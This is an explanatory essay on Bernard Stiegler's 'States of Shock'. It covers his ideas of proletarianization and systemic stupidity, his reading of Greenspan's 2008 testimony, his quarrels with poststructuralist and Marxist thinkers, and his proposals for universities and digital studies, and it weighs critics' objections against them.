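# Bernard Stiegler's "States of Shock": stupidity, knowledge and the university

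## Technology, lost knowledge and the crash of 2008

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. In *States of Shock* (French 2012, English translation by Daniel Ross 2015), he argued that the way industrial societies work now systematically produces stupidity, and that philosophy and the universities have failed to resist it. The French subtitle, *Bêtise et savoir au XXIe siècle*, pairs knowledge with *bêtise*, which means both stupidity and a stupid act. The book draws on a theory of technology that Stiegler had been developing since the 1990s and on the 2008 financial crisis, which he took as evidence for that theory.

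Stiegler began studying philosophy in prison. He had been a member of the French Communist Party in his youth and was imprisoned for armed robbery at the end of the 1970s, as the introduction to Ballast's interview *Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée* (2019) mentions. He later wrote a doctorate under Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of deconstruction. He then helped run INA, the French national broadcasting archive, co-founded the association Ars Industrialis in 2005, and directed a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris.

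### Memory outside the body

Stiegler's account of technology starts from memory. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had distinguished two ways the mind retains the past. Someone listening to a melody keeps the last note in mind as the next one sounds, which is primary retention. Recalling the melody the next day is secondary retention. The two affect each other, so a second hearing of the same melody differs from the first. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is memory stored outside the body in a made object, such as a text, a film or a database. Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, stresses that any object that supports memory counts, from a flint tool to a smartphone, because knowledge accumulates in such objects and passes through them between generations. Stiegler calls tools, techniques and recording media together "technics", and holds that they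 are part of what makes humans human.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their own memories. In 1972 Derrida drew attention to the dialogue's use of the word *pharmakon*, which in Greek means both a poison and a remedy, and Stiegler later applied it to technology in general. *The Mourning of Work in For a New Critique of Political Economy* quotes him as writing that memory stored in objects may bring about "the proletarianization of the life of the mind" or may equally sharpen the mind's critical powers. A written proof, for example, allows one reader to skip the reasoning and another to check it line by line. To Stiegler, it matters whether people reabsorb what they have stored in objects.

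Stiegler takes the word "proletarianization" from Marx, but his proletarian is someone who has lost knowledge, whatever they own or earn. Once a skill passes into a machine, nobody needs to learn it, and after a while nobody can. Manche quotes Stiegler's description of this in *Automatic Society* (2015) as "an exteriorization without return". In *Unchained melodies of the new proletariat*, a review of his book on the economic crisis, Zechner and Rübner Hansen point out that he distinguishes proletarianization from poverty. Rich people can suffer it too, which matters for what he goes on to say about bankers.

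Stiegler describes this history as three losses of knowledge. In the nineteenth century, factory workers lost their know-how (*savoir-faire*) as the skill was built into machines and workers were left to tend them. In the twentieth, consumers lost their knowledge of how to live (*savoir-vivre*) as marketing and mass media began to shape their habits and wants, and products went out of date too fast for anyone to form settled ways of living with them. In the twenty-first, people are losing theoretical knowledge (*savoir-théoriser*), the ability to work out why something is so, as software takes over decisions as well as tasks. Manche notes that the losses add up, so people today suffer all three at once.

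In *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, Dillet (2017) is sympathetic to Stiegler but finds his notion of proletarianization muddled. He argues that Stiegler says too little about alienation, Marx's term for the worker's separation from his own nature and the world, for readers to distinguish it from proletarianization. Stiegler also calls Plato the first thinker of proletarianization, which stretches one diagnosis from ancient Athens to the present. Dillet thinks that forgetting how to spell because of a word processor is not comparable to a central banker losing his grip on the financial economy. He also warns against confusing proletarianization, which has a history and can be tied to particular machines, with stupidity, which in the sense Stiegler borrows from Gilles Deleuze belongs to the structure of thought in any period. If too many things count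 as symptoms, he adds, people may give up trying to address them.

These complaints seem fair, and they suggest that the financial case is convincing only if one can say which knowledge was lost, who lost it, and what it went into.

### The crash as systemic stupidity

Stiegler responded to the crash quickly, publishing *For a New Critique of Political Economy* in French in 2009 and *What Makes Life Worth Living* in 2010. The 2010 English volume with the first title also contains part of the second book. In the 2009 book he treats the crash as the breakdown of a whole economic model. In his account, twentieth-century industry had dealt with its tendency to overproduce by training people to consume. But constant stimulation wore out the desire it depended on, and debt filled the gap, bringing speculation and short-term thinking. The publisher's description of *What Makes Life Worth Living*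 similarly presents consumerism as a new stage in the history of proletarianization. In its *Manifesto 2010* (2010), Ars Industrialis recalled that it had predicted an "unprecedented global economic crisis" at its founding, and described securitization, the bundling of loans into tradable securities, as the catalyst.

*Author Spotlight*, an essay on Stiegler for readers of the journal *Management Learning*, quotes his claim in *For a New Critique* that the consumerist model has produced "a systemic stupidity that structurally prevents the reconstitution of a long-term horizon". This stupidity comes from how a system works, however intelligent the people in it are. Zechner and Rübner Hansen object that Stiegler pays little attention to the fall in Western real wages over the previous 25 to 30 years, which might explain a good deal of household borrowing without any theory of knowledge.

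An invented mortgage can illustrate what he has in mind. A couple can afford a house only if its price keeps rising, because they plan to refinance in two years. A loan officer might learn this by talking to them, but instead a broker types their income and credit score into a program, which approves the loan. The lender sells the loan to a bank, which pools it with 999 others. In the pool the couple are a row in a table with a 5 per cent chance of default, a figure based on years of rising prices. A rating agency's own model predicts about 50 defaults in the pool. The safest slice of the security loses nothing until defaults pass 100, so the agency gives that slice its top grade. A pension fund abroad enters the grade into its risk software and buys the slice.

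Then prices fall, nobody can refinance, and so 300 borrowers default at once. Everyone has followed procedure, but nobody at the first desk passed on the crucial fact that the 5 per cent figure held only while prices rose. In Stiegler's terms, judgement of the borrower has passed into the models, and no person has resumed it.

Officials who had watched the crisis described it in similar terms. At a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing, published as *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), former Treasury Secretary John Snow recalled that banks used to have credit committees, which asked whether the borrower could repay, how, and against what collateral. He thought securitization had weakened that work. Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, said analysts could not track whether each mortgage exceeded the value of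 the house or whether the borrower was keeping up payments.

### Greenspan's testimony

Stiegler was interested in one witness at that hearing on 23 October 2008, Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1987 to 2006. Mathieu Larnaudie, another French writer, also wrote about figures ruined by the crisis. His novel *Les Effondrés* ("The Collapsed", 2010) includes Greenspan without naming him, and Watt (2024) reads it alongside Stiegler's work in *The Saints of the Crisis*.

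Stiegler returned to Greenspan's testimony for about a decade. According to Dillet, he treats it as an admission of lost knowledge on page 47 of *For a New Critique*. Stiegler (2018) refers readers to *Automatic Society* for the argument. The fullest version is a note in *The Age of Disruption* (French 2016, English 2019), reproduced in *Author Spotlight*. There, Stiegler says Greenspan testified that he "was proletarianized by the automation of financial decision-making". Stiegler calls this an alibi, but one that "does not seem totally wrong or deceitful". He argues that the financial system conceals its own risks, and that because only algorithms can calculate them, nobody can decide how much risk to take. He puts it more strongly in Fondation Gabriel Péri's *Demain, le temps des automates*, where he says Greenspan told Congress that he no longer understood how the automated system worked,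 and so confessed that all his economic knowledge had gone into the machines.

The transcript supports part of this. Greenspan described a vast system for managing and pricing risk that mathematicians and finance experts had built using advances in computing. He said the "whole intellectual edifice" collapsed in the summer of 2007 because the data in the models generally covered only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria". Investors had accepted the agencies' ratings uncritically. These points fit the invented mortgage rather well.

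Greenspan made his most personal admission when the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, pressed him on his ideology. He said he had found "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world. By this he meant the belief that banks, out of self-interest, would protect their own shareholders, not a piece of software. When he said he still did not fully understand why "it" happened, he was referring to the failure of that safeguard. He said he had held this view of the world for 40 years or more, so it was much older than the mortgage securities that brought the system down.

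Greenspan had also been warned. Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised worries about predatory lending with him in about 2000, and Greenspan told the committee he had doubted that intervention would succeed. Representative John Tierney read out a 1994 law that required the Federal Reserve to prohibit abusive practices in mortgage refinancing. Tierney estimated that the rules it adopted in 2001 left about 99 per cent of subprime loans untouched. Since Greenspan overruled a warning on principle, it is not obvious that he had lost his knowledge to a computer.

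### Could anyone have known?

Greenspan's other defence was that nobody could have seen the crisis coming. "We are not smart enough as people," he told the committee, and he said he had recognised the housing bubble in early 2006. The American economist Dean Baker answered the following week in *Greenspan Says, 'Who Could Have Known?'*, on the news site Common Dreams. Baker wrote that the bubble was easy to see by the summer of 2002. House prices had tracked inflation for a hundred years, then risen much faster from 1996. Rents had not followed, and by 2002 they were falling in real terms. Since people can choose between renting and buying, prices and rents should move roughly together, and nothing in supply or demand explained the gap. Baker argued that the damage was foreseeable too, because households spend an extra 5 to 7 cents a year for each dollar of housing wealth. Losing what became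 an $8 trillion bubble would therefore cut annual consumption by $400 billion to $560 billion.

Baker's account is hard to reconcile with Stiegler's. If Baker is right, people at the Federal Reserve could have seen the bubble by comparing two price series, and no algorithm had taken away their ability to do so. Their failure then looks like bad judgement or an unwillingness to act. Baker suggests that this happens partly because economists who fail this badly keep their jobs and go on making policy.

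Stiegler's best reply starts by granting that Baker knew about the bubble. Systemic stupidity is possible even when some individuals see the problem, provided that what they see doesn't change what the system does. Waxman put the Federal Reserve's economic research staff at 450, about half of them economists with doctorates, and Baker says that the vast majority of economists missed the bubble. A profession full of skilled modellers who do not ask why house prices should rise faster than rents is a fair example of lost theoretical knowledge. Stiegler's account is strongest on the purchase of "garbage mortgages buried in complex derivative instruments", which Baker concedes he had not expected so many investors to buy.

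Greenspan's testimony supports Stiegler's argument better than the confession Stiegler attributed to him. Greenspan had trusted banks to police themselves because, in his experience, their loan officers knew far more about borrowers than any regulator did. But he also told the committee that lenders were selling their loans so fast that they "did not have the incentive to evaluate the credit quality". His case for light regulation therefore depended on knowledge of borrowers that no one in the mortgage market had a reason to acquire any more.

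Still, having no incentive to use a skill is different from having lost it. Greenspan wanted firms that package loans to keep a meaningful part of the resulting securities, and Snow wanted the original lenders to keep a percentage of each loan. If careful lending returned within months of such a rule, the knowledge had only been idle, and the trouble lay in incentives and oversight, much as Baker thought. If banks had nobody left who could judge a borrower, that would be proletarianization in Stiegler's sense. Deciding between the two would take evidence of what bank staff could still do in 2008, which a central banker's testimony cannot provide. As things stand, Stiegler's reading is plausible for the chain between borrower and investor but weak for Greenspan himself.

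By 2012 Stiegler was putting more weight on politics. In Basta !'s *Bernard Stiegler : « Le marketing détruit tous les outils du savoir »* (2012), an interview from the year *States of Shock* appeared in French, he traced the system that collapsed in 2008 to the Chicago school's free-market economists and their programme of deregulation. He said the programme destroyed knowledge by dismantling the institutions that carry it, including families, schools and political parties. This account concerns choices that people made, and it is closer to Baker's than the later note on Greenspan is.

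*States of Shock* also blames philosophers. According to its abstract, philosophy gave up the critique of political economy in the second half of the twentieth century. Poststructuralism, the thought of French philosophers such as Derrida, Deleuze and Lyotard, then left its heirs "helpless and disarmed" before the reign of stupidity and a worldwide economic crisis. Dillet reports that the book goes further, accusing these thinkers of becoming complicit in the remaking of society on market lines by calling for resistance without proposing any alternative.

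## Stupidity and shock in the book of 2012

In the six chapters of Part One, "Pharmacology of Stupidity", Stiegler asks how knowledge turns into stupidity and why recent French philosophy did so little about it. The three chapters of Part Two, "The University With Conditions", are about schools and universities. In *States of Shock by Bernard Stiegler*, a review for *Philosophy Now*, Benson mentions that Stiegler suggests reading Part Two first, to see what is at stake. Benson also warns that Part One is difficult for anyone who doesn't already know Derrida, Lyotard and Deleuze.

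### Reason as a conquest

Stiegler starts from two books of 1944. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that reason was shrinking into rationalization, the calculation of efficient means to ends that nobody examines. They warned that the Enlightenment would doom itself unless its heirs reflected on this regression. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi described the attempt to organize society through a "self-regulating market", with labour and land for sale like anything else. Almost seventy years later, Stiegler doubts that anyone has reflected on the regression as Adorno and Horkheimer urged.

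Stiegler complains that the French translation of Adorno and Horkheimer turns *Aufklärung* (enlightenment) into *la Raison*. With a capital letter, reason sounds like an impersonal power, and he wants to preserve the sense that enlightenment was something people did. In Kant's account, they dared to think for themselves and so came of age. Everyone is able to reason, but how many people actually do it depends on history and on the company they keep.

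This is why Stiegler calls reason a conquest that people must always remake. A mathematician's grandchildren aren't born understanding her proofs, so someone has to take them through the steps again. People must also defend reason against itself, because a method that once took thought can become a routine that nobody questions.

Stiegler adds an argument about memory. People need texts, diagrams and recordings to hand reasoning on, and he counts these as tertiary retention. He suggests that later thinkers failed to take up Adorno and Horkheimer's warning because they never analysed these supports. Meanwhile, he argues, industry has taken control of them from public institutions and scholars and handed it to the market. This lets him explain how the market Polanyi described could damage reason as Adorno and Horkheimer understood it. But he overstates the change, since most European children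 in 2012 still learned to read in state schools from publicly paid teachers. His claim fits television and search engines much better.

### The state of shock

The shock in the title occurs when a new technology upsets a way of life that people had built around an older one. The technical change first suspends existing habits, beliefs and institutions. A new epoch begins only when people have formed new knowledge and new ways of living around the technology. Stiegler calls this two-stage process the "doubly epokhal redoubling", from the Greek *epokhē* (suspension), also the root of "epoch". He explains it in a passage of *The Age of Disruption* collected in *le double redoublement épokhal*, a page of reading notes on the term.

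Cars are a simple example. In 1900 people walked, traded and let their children play in the street, and the rules everyone knew were suited to the speed of a horse. Cars made those rules useless, and many people died. Over the following decades governments introduced driving tests and traffic lights, and parents taught their children to look both ways.

In his Nanjing lectures, which the same notes quote, Stiegler accepts an initial shock as normal, since a new technology may well start by short-circuiting people's judgement. He worries that the second moment, the rebuilding, may never come. In *The Age of Disruption*, four years after *States of Shock*, he wrote that digital technology "gives absolutely no place to the second moment". In a later essay, *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he writes that technological change always produces stupidity, and borrows the word "torpor"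 from Adam Smith, who used it for the mind of a labourer who spends his life on a few simple operations.

Stiegler takes his politics of shock from the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein. She argued in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) that followers of the Chicago school economist Milton Friedman exploited coups, wars and disasters to push through privatization while people were too disoriented to resist. Her cases include Chile after the coup of 1973 and the schools of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. According to the publisher's description, Stiegler thinks critics must take account of this, but he holds that a permanent state of shock has prevailed since the industrial revolution began. Consumerism then intensified it through "creative destruction", the constant replacement of old products and firms by new ones.

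Klein's shocks happen at particular times and benefit particular people, so a reporter can ask who drafted the plan and who made money from it, and a country can recover. In Stiegler's version, nobody needs to have planned anything, because the next technology arrives before people have adjusted to the last. That might explain why people in rich countries at peace also feel they can't keep up. But during the two hundred years this shock has lasted, Europeans built mass schooling, trade unions and public health services, which look very much like the rebuilding that is supposed to follow a shock. Stiegler needs some way to tell whether the rebuilding is late or is not coming at all, and calling the shock permanent makes that harder.

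### Deleuze and Derrida on bêtise

The claim that shock makes people stupid depends on what stupidity means. In *Difference and Repetition* (1968), Deleuze distinguished stupidity from error. Turner (2016), in *Ideology and Post-structuralism after Bernard Stiegler*, quotes his description of stupidity as an inability "to constitute, comprehend or determine a problem". Someone who adds seven and five and gets thirteen has made an error that a second look will fix, whereas a stupid person may get every sum right and still miss the problem. The analysts who calculated mortgage default rates before 2008 without asking what the rates depended on would be an example of stupidity.

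*L'hiver de la pensée* (Baranzoni and Vignola, 2014) pairs two further claims from Deleuze. Deleuze calls stupidity a "transcendental" question, meaning that it belongs to the conditions of thinking itself, so clever people are not exempt. He also calls it a properly human form of bestiality. In his view, animals cannot be stupid because their fixed forms of life protect them. Humans have to give form to something formless beneath their thoughts, and sometimes it surfaces and they cannot shape it.

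Derrida did not equate stupidity with ignorance either. *Natasha Lushetich on Stupidity* (Lushetich, 2022) cites his remark that even the most knowledgeable people sometimes catch themselves doing something really stupid, usually because they weren't paying attention. In the 2001–2002 seminar that became *The Beast and the Sovereign*, he disputed the line between humans and animals. The word *bêtise* (stupidity) contains *bête* (beast), yet Deleuze reserves it for humans. Derrida suspected an old habit of philosophers, who lump every species from the worm to the chimpanzee together as "the Animal" and then define humans by what it lacks. He saw no good reason why fixed forms should protect all other animals from stupidity and leave only humans exposed to it.

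Stiegler replies in the second chapter, which also appeared separately as *Doing and Saying Stupid Things in The Twentieth Century* (2014). He agrees with Deleuze that stupidity is proper to humans but gives a different reason. Crogan explains in the talk *Automatic Society*, named after a later book by Stiegler, that humans can be stupid because they live by technics, while other animals live by instinct. Humans depend on tools and records that they weren't born knowing how to use.

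The rest of the answer comes from Simondon's idea of individuation, which Deleuze had also used. A person becomes a distinct individual by working on the language, habits and ideas of a group, and the group changes too as its members do this. When the process fails, the person falls back on the group's ready-made opinions, a condition Deleuze called baseness.

Crogan gives a good example from his own teaching. He thinks his students are stupid when they come to class without having done the reading, because they rely on what they picked up at school and from the media. But he finds himself stupid too when he rereads a text he has set, as he sometimes discovers that he missed something or no longer agrees with it, and realises that he had been teaching old conclusions without thinking about them. Knowing more would not have prevented this, because he had stopped examining what he already knew.

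Stiegler extends the point to repetition, which Deleuze had said can both kill and heal. He argues that it can do both only because humans can repeat things by means outside their bodies and minds. A musical score and an advertising jingle are both made objects that make repetition possible. A pianist may find something new in the score at each practice, whereas the hundredth hearing of the jingle adds nothing.

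This frees Deleuze's claim from any fixed human essence, but it only moves the line between humans and animals. Some West African chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and their young take years to learn how. If technics makes stupidity possible, these chimpanzees should be capable of a modest kind of stupidity. To deny this, Stiegler would have to say how much technics stupidity requires, a question Derrida would surely have asked.

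### The charge against poststructuralism

Stiegler found the heirs of Deleuze and Derrida disarmed in the face of the crisis, although this theory of stupidity should have prepared them for it. Baranzoni and Vignola distinguish the stupidity Deleuze described from systemic stupidity, which generalized proletarianization produces. This may help explain why the heirs were disarmed, since someone who knows only Deleuze's kind can fight stupidity in themselves and still have nothing to say about the economy that produces it in everyone. The distinction also answers part of Dillet's complaint that Stiegler conflates stupidity with proletarianization.

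Turner traces the failure to a theory of desire. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari argued that desire directly produces social life, including its most repressive forms, and they later wrote that "there is no ideology and never has been". Stiegler draws on Freud to object. Drives use up their objects and move on, but desire binds them to something a person keeps caring about, such as a craft or an idea of justice. This binding depends on upbringing and shared techniques, so it can be broken, and Stiegler thinks marketing breaks it. If desire were always present and productive, as Deleuze and Guattari held, nobody could accuse marketing of destroying it.

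Lyotard is harder to accuse of ignoring the problem. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) he predicted that computers would detach knowledge from the people who know it and that producers would make it for sale, which comes close to Stiegler's diagnosis. The fourth chapter's title refers to Lyotard's "differend", a dispute that no judge can settle fairly because the two sides share no common terms. One of Lyotard's examples is a worker who can plead before a labour tribunal only by describing work as a commodity sold for a time. Lyotard thought philosophers should bear witness to such disputes. This view, however, fits the complaint Dillet reports that these thinkers called for resistance without offering an alternative.

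Still, it is too strong to say that they gave up the critique of political economy. Derrida published a book on Marx in 1993, and Deleuze and Guattari called their two-volume work *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*. By Turner's summary, Deleuze and Guattari argued that capitalism frees people from older social codes only to tie them to the production of surplus value. Turner also quotes a passage from their second volume in which desire is always assembled. This is much closer to Stiegler's view than Stiegler admits, and Turner concludes that Stiegler's reading of them is incomplete.

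Benson makes a narrower charge that seems easier to defend. He says a flamboyant hostility to the Enlightenment became fashionable under these writers' influence, but largely because people misrepresented them, which puts more of the blame on their heirs.

### Hegel, Marx and the machine

Stiegler then returns to the philosophers his teachers had argued with, including Hegel. In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), mind comes to know itself by putting itself into the world, in works, laws and language, and then recognising itself there. This process ends in absolute knowledge, when nothing remains foreign to mind. Stiegler agrees that knowledge has to be put into the world, but he does not think mind will necessarily recover it. Turner quotes his statement in *States of Shock* that exteriorization is both the "condition" of knowledge and "the possibility of its loss". Any rational knowledge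 may one day serve stupidity, so no knowledge is absolute.

Hegel's bondsman has to make things for a master, and in shaping them he discovers a mind of his own. By contrast, in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858, the factory worker's skill passes into the machine and the worker no longer needs it. Stiegler draws on Simondon to interpret this passage, often called the "Fragment on Machines". In Simondon's account, the machine takes over the job of carrying the tools. Workers used to become distinct individuals by mastering those tools, but now their work is only monotonous.

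Stiegler titled this chapter "Beyond Two Marxist and Post-Structuralist Misunderstandings". Manche's article *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* quotes a passage in which he argues that Marxists mistake the proletariat for the working class. He means "the non-working class", those who have lost their knowledge. The poststructuralist misunderstanding is presumably the theory of desire.

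Manche is also the harshest critic of Stiegler's reading of Marx, though she argues mainly from Stiegler's other works. One of her objections concerns the translation of a footnote in *Capital* where Marx regrets that nobody has written a critical history of technology. Stiegler builds on this footnote in the first volume of *Technics and Time*. Manche says the German clearly presents technology as a means of uncovering the relations between people in production, while the French can suggest that technology creates those relations. This is awkward for Stiegler, who complains about the French translation of *Aufklärung*. But the footnote is not in the *Grundrisse*, and Manche says that translation is only part of the problem, so her objection does little to weaken *States of Shock*.

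Manche's history of how people read the Fragment is more useful. Italian Workerists, militants who distrusted the trade unions, published a translation in 1964 and at first read it alongside *Capital*. From the 1970s, thinkers such as Antonio Negri increasingly read it by itself, as a prophecy that technology would carry society beyond capitalism. The economist Yann Moulier-Boutang brought this tradition to France, and Stiegler drew on his work. According to Manche, readers lost sight of Marx's remark in the same text that the need to accumulate capital would increasingly determine the course of science and technology.

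Manche also brings in Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, from whom Marx had learned. Babbage held that a new machine imitates and replaces an existing division of labour. If so, much of the skill had gone before the machine arrived. Suppose a mill owner splits a weaver's trade into ten simple jobs because unskilled workers are cheaper, and later buys a machine that does all ten. Stiegler would say that the weaver's knowledge passed into the machine, but most of it had already been lost when the owner divided up the work.

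Featherstone (2014), in *Stiegler's University*, presents Stiegler as a fierce critic of a society that subordinates everything to profit. This seems to contradict Manche because the two mean different things by profit. Featherstone means a value, the only one people still recognise, while Manche means a pressure on firms, which decides whether the mill owner divides the work or buys the machine. Stiegler has a lot to say about profit as a value. In the opening of *States of Shock* he also blames the market for taking over the means of memory, but he describes what workers lose much better than he explains why owners take it from them. Featherstone grants something similar when he says that one could fault Stiegler for failing to explain divisions of class and race.

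### Stupidity as the object of critique

Turner makes the best case for the book by considering what it contributes to the theory of ideology. Critics of ideology have traditionally claimed to uncover a truth that false beliefs conceal. Many poststructuralists replied that no critic has privileged access to the truth, but this left them unable to say what was wrong with any of the rival beliefs they described. Turner reads Stiegler as offering an alternative to both. On this reading, every society lives by beliefs and arrangements that people made and could have made differently. Ideology makes these look natural, and stupidity is the resulting inability to rethink them. A critic therefore only needs to show where and how people have lost the ability to change their minds about society, which doesn't require possessing the truth about it.

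Turner uses marketing as the example, because it presents consumption as simply what people want. The treatment of Greece after 2008 may be a better one. Baranzoni and Vignola call it the best example of systemic stupidity and blame the doctrine that "there is no alternative" to austerity, which they think took hold of the people in power first of all.

They also criticise the opposition. Italian activists in the 1970s invented free radio stations such as Radio Alice in Bologna, while the Occupy movement of 2011 organised on Facebook and so handed its data to the companies it opposed. They conclude that even the critics could not come up with a clear alternative. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the 1970s, since the police shut most of those stations down.

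Turner's standard is hard to apply. Members of a conspiracy movement constantly rethink received ideas, so by this standard they should count as unusually free of stupidity. Stiegler could answer that such a movement is "gregarious", a word he takes from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan for people who take their bearings only from the group. But scientists also take most of their beliefs from a group, and they are usually right to. To tell which group is still thinking, a critic has to ask whether its members check their ideas against anything outside the group. That test relies on a truth that holds for more than one group, whereas Turner allows the critic only a truth particular to each situation.

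## What the book asks of universities

Stiegler titled Part Two "The University With Conditions" in reply to "The University Without Condition", a lecture Derrida gave at Stanford in 1998. Derrida held that ordinary academic freedom is not enough, and that members of a modern university should be free to question anything in public. He called the university "a place apart", as Soziopolis' *The university and its critics* notes. He knew no such university existed, and presented his thesis as a profession of faith in the university and its humanities.

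Stiegler wants scholars to have this freedom too, but he insists that it rests on material conditions. To question a doctrine, scholars need copies of it, somewhere to publish a reply, and years of training in reading both. A company that owns the archive, or decides what a search of it brings up, can limit their freedom without forbidding anything. Mui and Murphy (2019), in *The University of the Future*, call his reply a "deconstruction of a deconstruction". That seems apt, because Derrida had argued that philosophers depend on writing while treating it as secondary, and Stiegler finds that Derrida's account of the university similarly neglects the material conditions it depends on.

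Derrida wasn't quite so blind, since he spoke in the lecture about how computer networks were changing where scholars publish and argue. But he started from a principle, which is easier for a politician to borrow than an argument about who pays for the libraries. *The performative without condition*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, recalls that Valérie Pécresse, the French minister for higher education, quoted the lecture in January 2009 to support her policy of university autonomy. Many French academics went on strike against her reforms that winter.

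### Knowledge and information

Stiegler cares about the media that hold knowledge because of what people have to do to recover it. He explains this with Pythagoras's theorem, an example that Benson retells. In a right-angled triangle with shorter sides a and b and longest side h, a² + b² = h². If a builder needs a brace from a point on the floor 3 metres from the wall to a point 4 metres up the wall, the brace must be 5 metres long, since 9 + 16 = 25. A builder who has only memorised the formula has information, which is enough for this job.

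Knowledge means understanding why the formula always holds. Four copies of the triangle fit into the corners of a square tray with sides of length a + b, so that along every edge one triangle's side a meets the next one's side b. Their long sides, each of length h, surround a gap in the middle. Where two triangles meet on the edge, their angles add up to 90 degrees, which leaves 90 degrees for the corner of the gap. The gap is therefore a square with an area of h².

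Now we slide the triangles together in pairs to make two rectangles, each a by b. We place one upright and the other on its side, in opposite corners of the tray. This leaves two square gaps, with areas a² and b². The tray and the triangles are the same size as before, so the total empty area is also unchanged, and a² + b² = h².

Someone who has followed these steps can work them out again without notes and see that they depend on the right angle. If the wall leans in and meets the floor at 60 degrees, the brace should be about 3.6 metres long, but a builder who knows only the formula may still cut it to 5 metres.

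In Bishop and Ross's dialogue *Technics, Time and the Internation*, Stiegler's translator Daniel Ross explains that a written proof is only information until a reader learns it again. But Gerard (2021), discussing Husserl's account of geometry's origin, calls the written record a condition of geometry's invention, because even an inventor has to revive a documented tradition. A university therefore has to look after both the records and the people who can rework them.

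Stiegler extends this to every subject. "Reason is formed," he writes, in a passage that the philosopher Bert Olivier quotes in a column for Thought Leader. He thinks it is formed by the disciplines, meaning bodies of knowledge that researchers have built up and their peers share and criticise. Learning a discipline also trains attention, because a student has to keep earlier findings in mind while looking for what might come next.

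Featherstone uses Socrates as an example. Anyone can look Socrates up in seconds, but getting to know his thought takes time. Featherstone sees that this sounds elitist, as if the remedy were for more people to read the classics. He replies that people who lose the memory of their history also lose the means to map inequality, including divisions of class and race, and to imagine a different future. On this view, Stiegler can leave those divisions aside because he is describing something everyone needs in order to see them.

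This is a good reason to teach history to everybody, but it leaves open who gets to learn it. A student who works 25 hours a week to pay the rent has less time for proofs than one whose parents pay it. If knowledge takes time, class affects who acquires it, and a theory of stupidity ought to explain that. In a later article, *Against the Humiliation of Thought*, Featherstone says that the "we" who must repair the culture potentially means "the educated, literate elites", which raises the charge of elitism again.

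### The case against the universities

Stiegler blames universities partly for submitting to economic competition, and he uses the European Commission as his example. In a passage that Benson quotes, Stiegler says the Commission gave up on making Europe a scholarly society and devoted itself to building a market, "submitting academic life solely to efficient causality". In Aristotle's terms, an efficient cause is what brings a thing about, as opposed to its purpose. A department judged only by efficient causality has to report how many of its graduates found jobs, but does not have to explain why its subject is worth knowing.

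European leaders did announce in 2000 that they wanted the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy, but "solely" goes too far. The European Research Council, which the EU set up in 2007, funds research on subjects that scholars choose themselves and judges proposals on their scientific quality.

Stiegler also accuses universities of complicity in the financial crash. In an earlier Thought Leader column, Olivier quotes him as saying that some academics consented to a ruinous financial system and that it sometimes compromised them. Olivier takes him to mean American economics professors. The accusation has some merit, since the 2010 documentary *Inside Job* showed that several prominent economists had taken money from the financial industry while advising on how to regulate it. But this looks like a conflict of interest, which disclosure rules can reduce without any reform of knowledge.

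The complaint about digital media matters more to Stiegler. In *Digital knowledge, obsessive computing, short-termism and need for a negentropic Web* (2016), he told the media scholar Roberto Simanowski that the early Web had worked by controversy and mutual criticism, as scholarship does. Its success then created a need for data centres, which required investors, and Silicon Valley lobbied for data formats that suited computation. He compared the sellers of digital services to drug dealers, but he didn't think Google and the other big companies had bad intentions. He thought the problem was that academics had not made it their job to work out what the technology does to people and how to use it well.

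Dawson (2016), in *‘Thou art a scholar; speak to it…’*, applies Stiegler's point about industry's control of memory to education, which now depends on the same global technical system as production. Unlike a publisher of printed textbooks, a company that runs a learning platform can see which page a pupil stopped reading and may redesign it accordingly.

Universities did study digital technology. Google began as a doctoral project at Stanford, and by 2012 many universities had departments of media studies as well as computer science. Stiegler has a better case against academics in other fields, such as the historians and lawyers who started using search engines in their work without treating them as part of their subject.

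Stiegler adds that teachers and parents have lost authority to the media. Adolescents normally become adults by arguing with their parents, but he thinks mass media have captured the attention this requires and directed it towards things to buy. He says the same is happening in the classroom, where there is now a "global economic war" over attention. According to Olivier, Stiegler believes that students no longer acknowledge what their teachers know.

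Olivier says that plenty of evidence supports the argument. But in the passages he and Benson quote, Stiegler interprets the decline of universities without establishing how large it is or when it began. He would need to compare students' reasoning over time to show that it had got worse, and to rule out other causes, such as larger classes, before blaming digital media. *Academically Adrift* (2011), by the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa, did provide some evidence of poor teaching. Of more than 2,300 students tested at 24 American colleges, about 45 per cent made no significant gains in critical thinking and writing during their first two years. Arum and Roksa put much of the blame on courses that demanded little reading or writing. Their findings support Stiegler's view that universities are failing to train reason, but lend less support to his explanation.

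### Digital studies

Simanowski asked Stiegler what he would do first as minister of education. He answered that he would also need to be minister of science and research. Digital media change how researchers produce knowledge, so a reform of teaching alone would come too late. He wanted new doctoral schools whose students would design new research instruments as well as study new objects.

Stiegler calls this work digital studies and distinguishes it from the digital humanities, which in his view use computers without rethinking the subject. A historian who searches ten thousand digitized letters for the word "liberty" is doing digital humanities. In digital studies, she would also ask how software classifies letters as political, and help build a tool that lets historians see and dispute those classifications. Stiegler did something like this with his own students, who read Aristotle on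 categories and then sorted data into categories themselves, because he regards a computer as a machine for producing categories.

Every discipline would have to study the digital tools it depends on. *Prolégomènes à un manifeste des études digitales* (2017) presents digital studies as a model for remaking the whole university rather than as a niche subject. The proposal is attractive because people would be studying tools they already rely on, but it is also expensive. Few historians can build software, and a department that hires someone who can may be unable to afford a medievalist as well.

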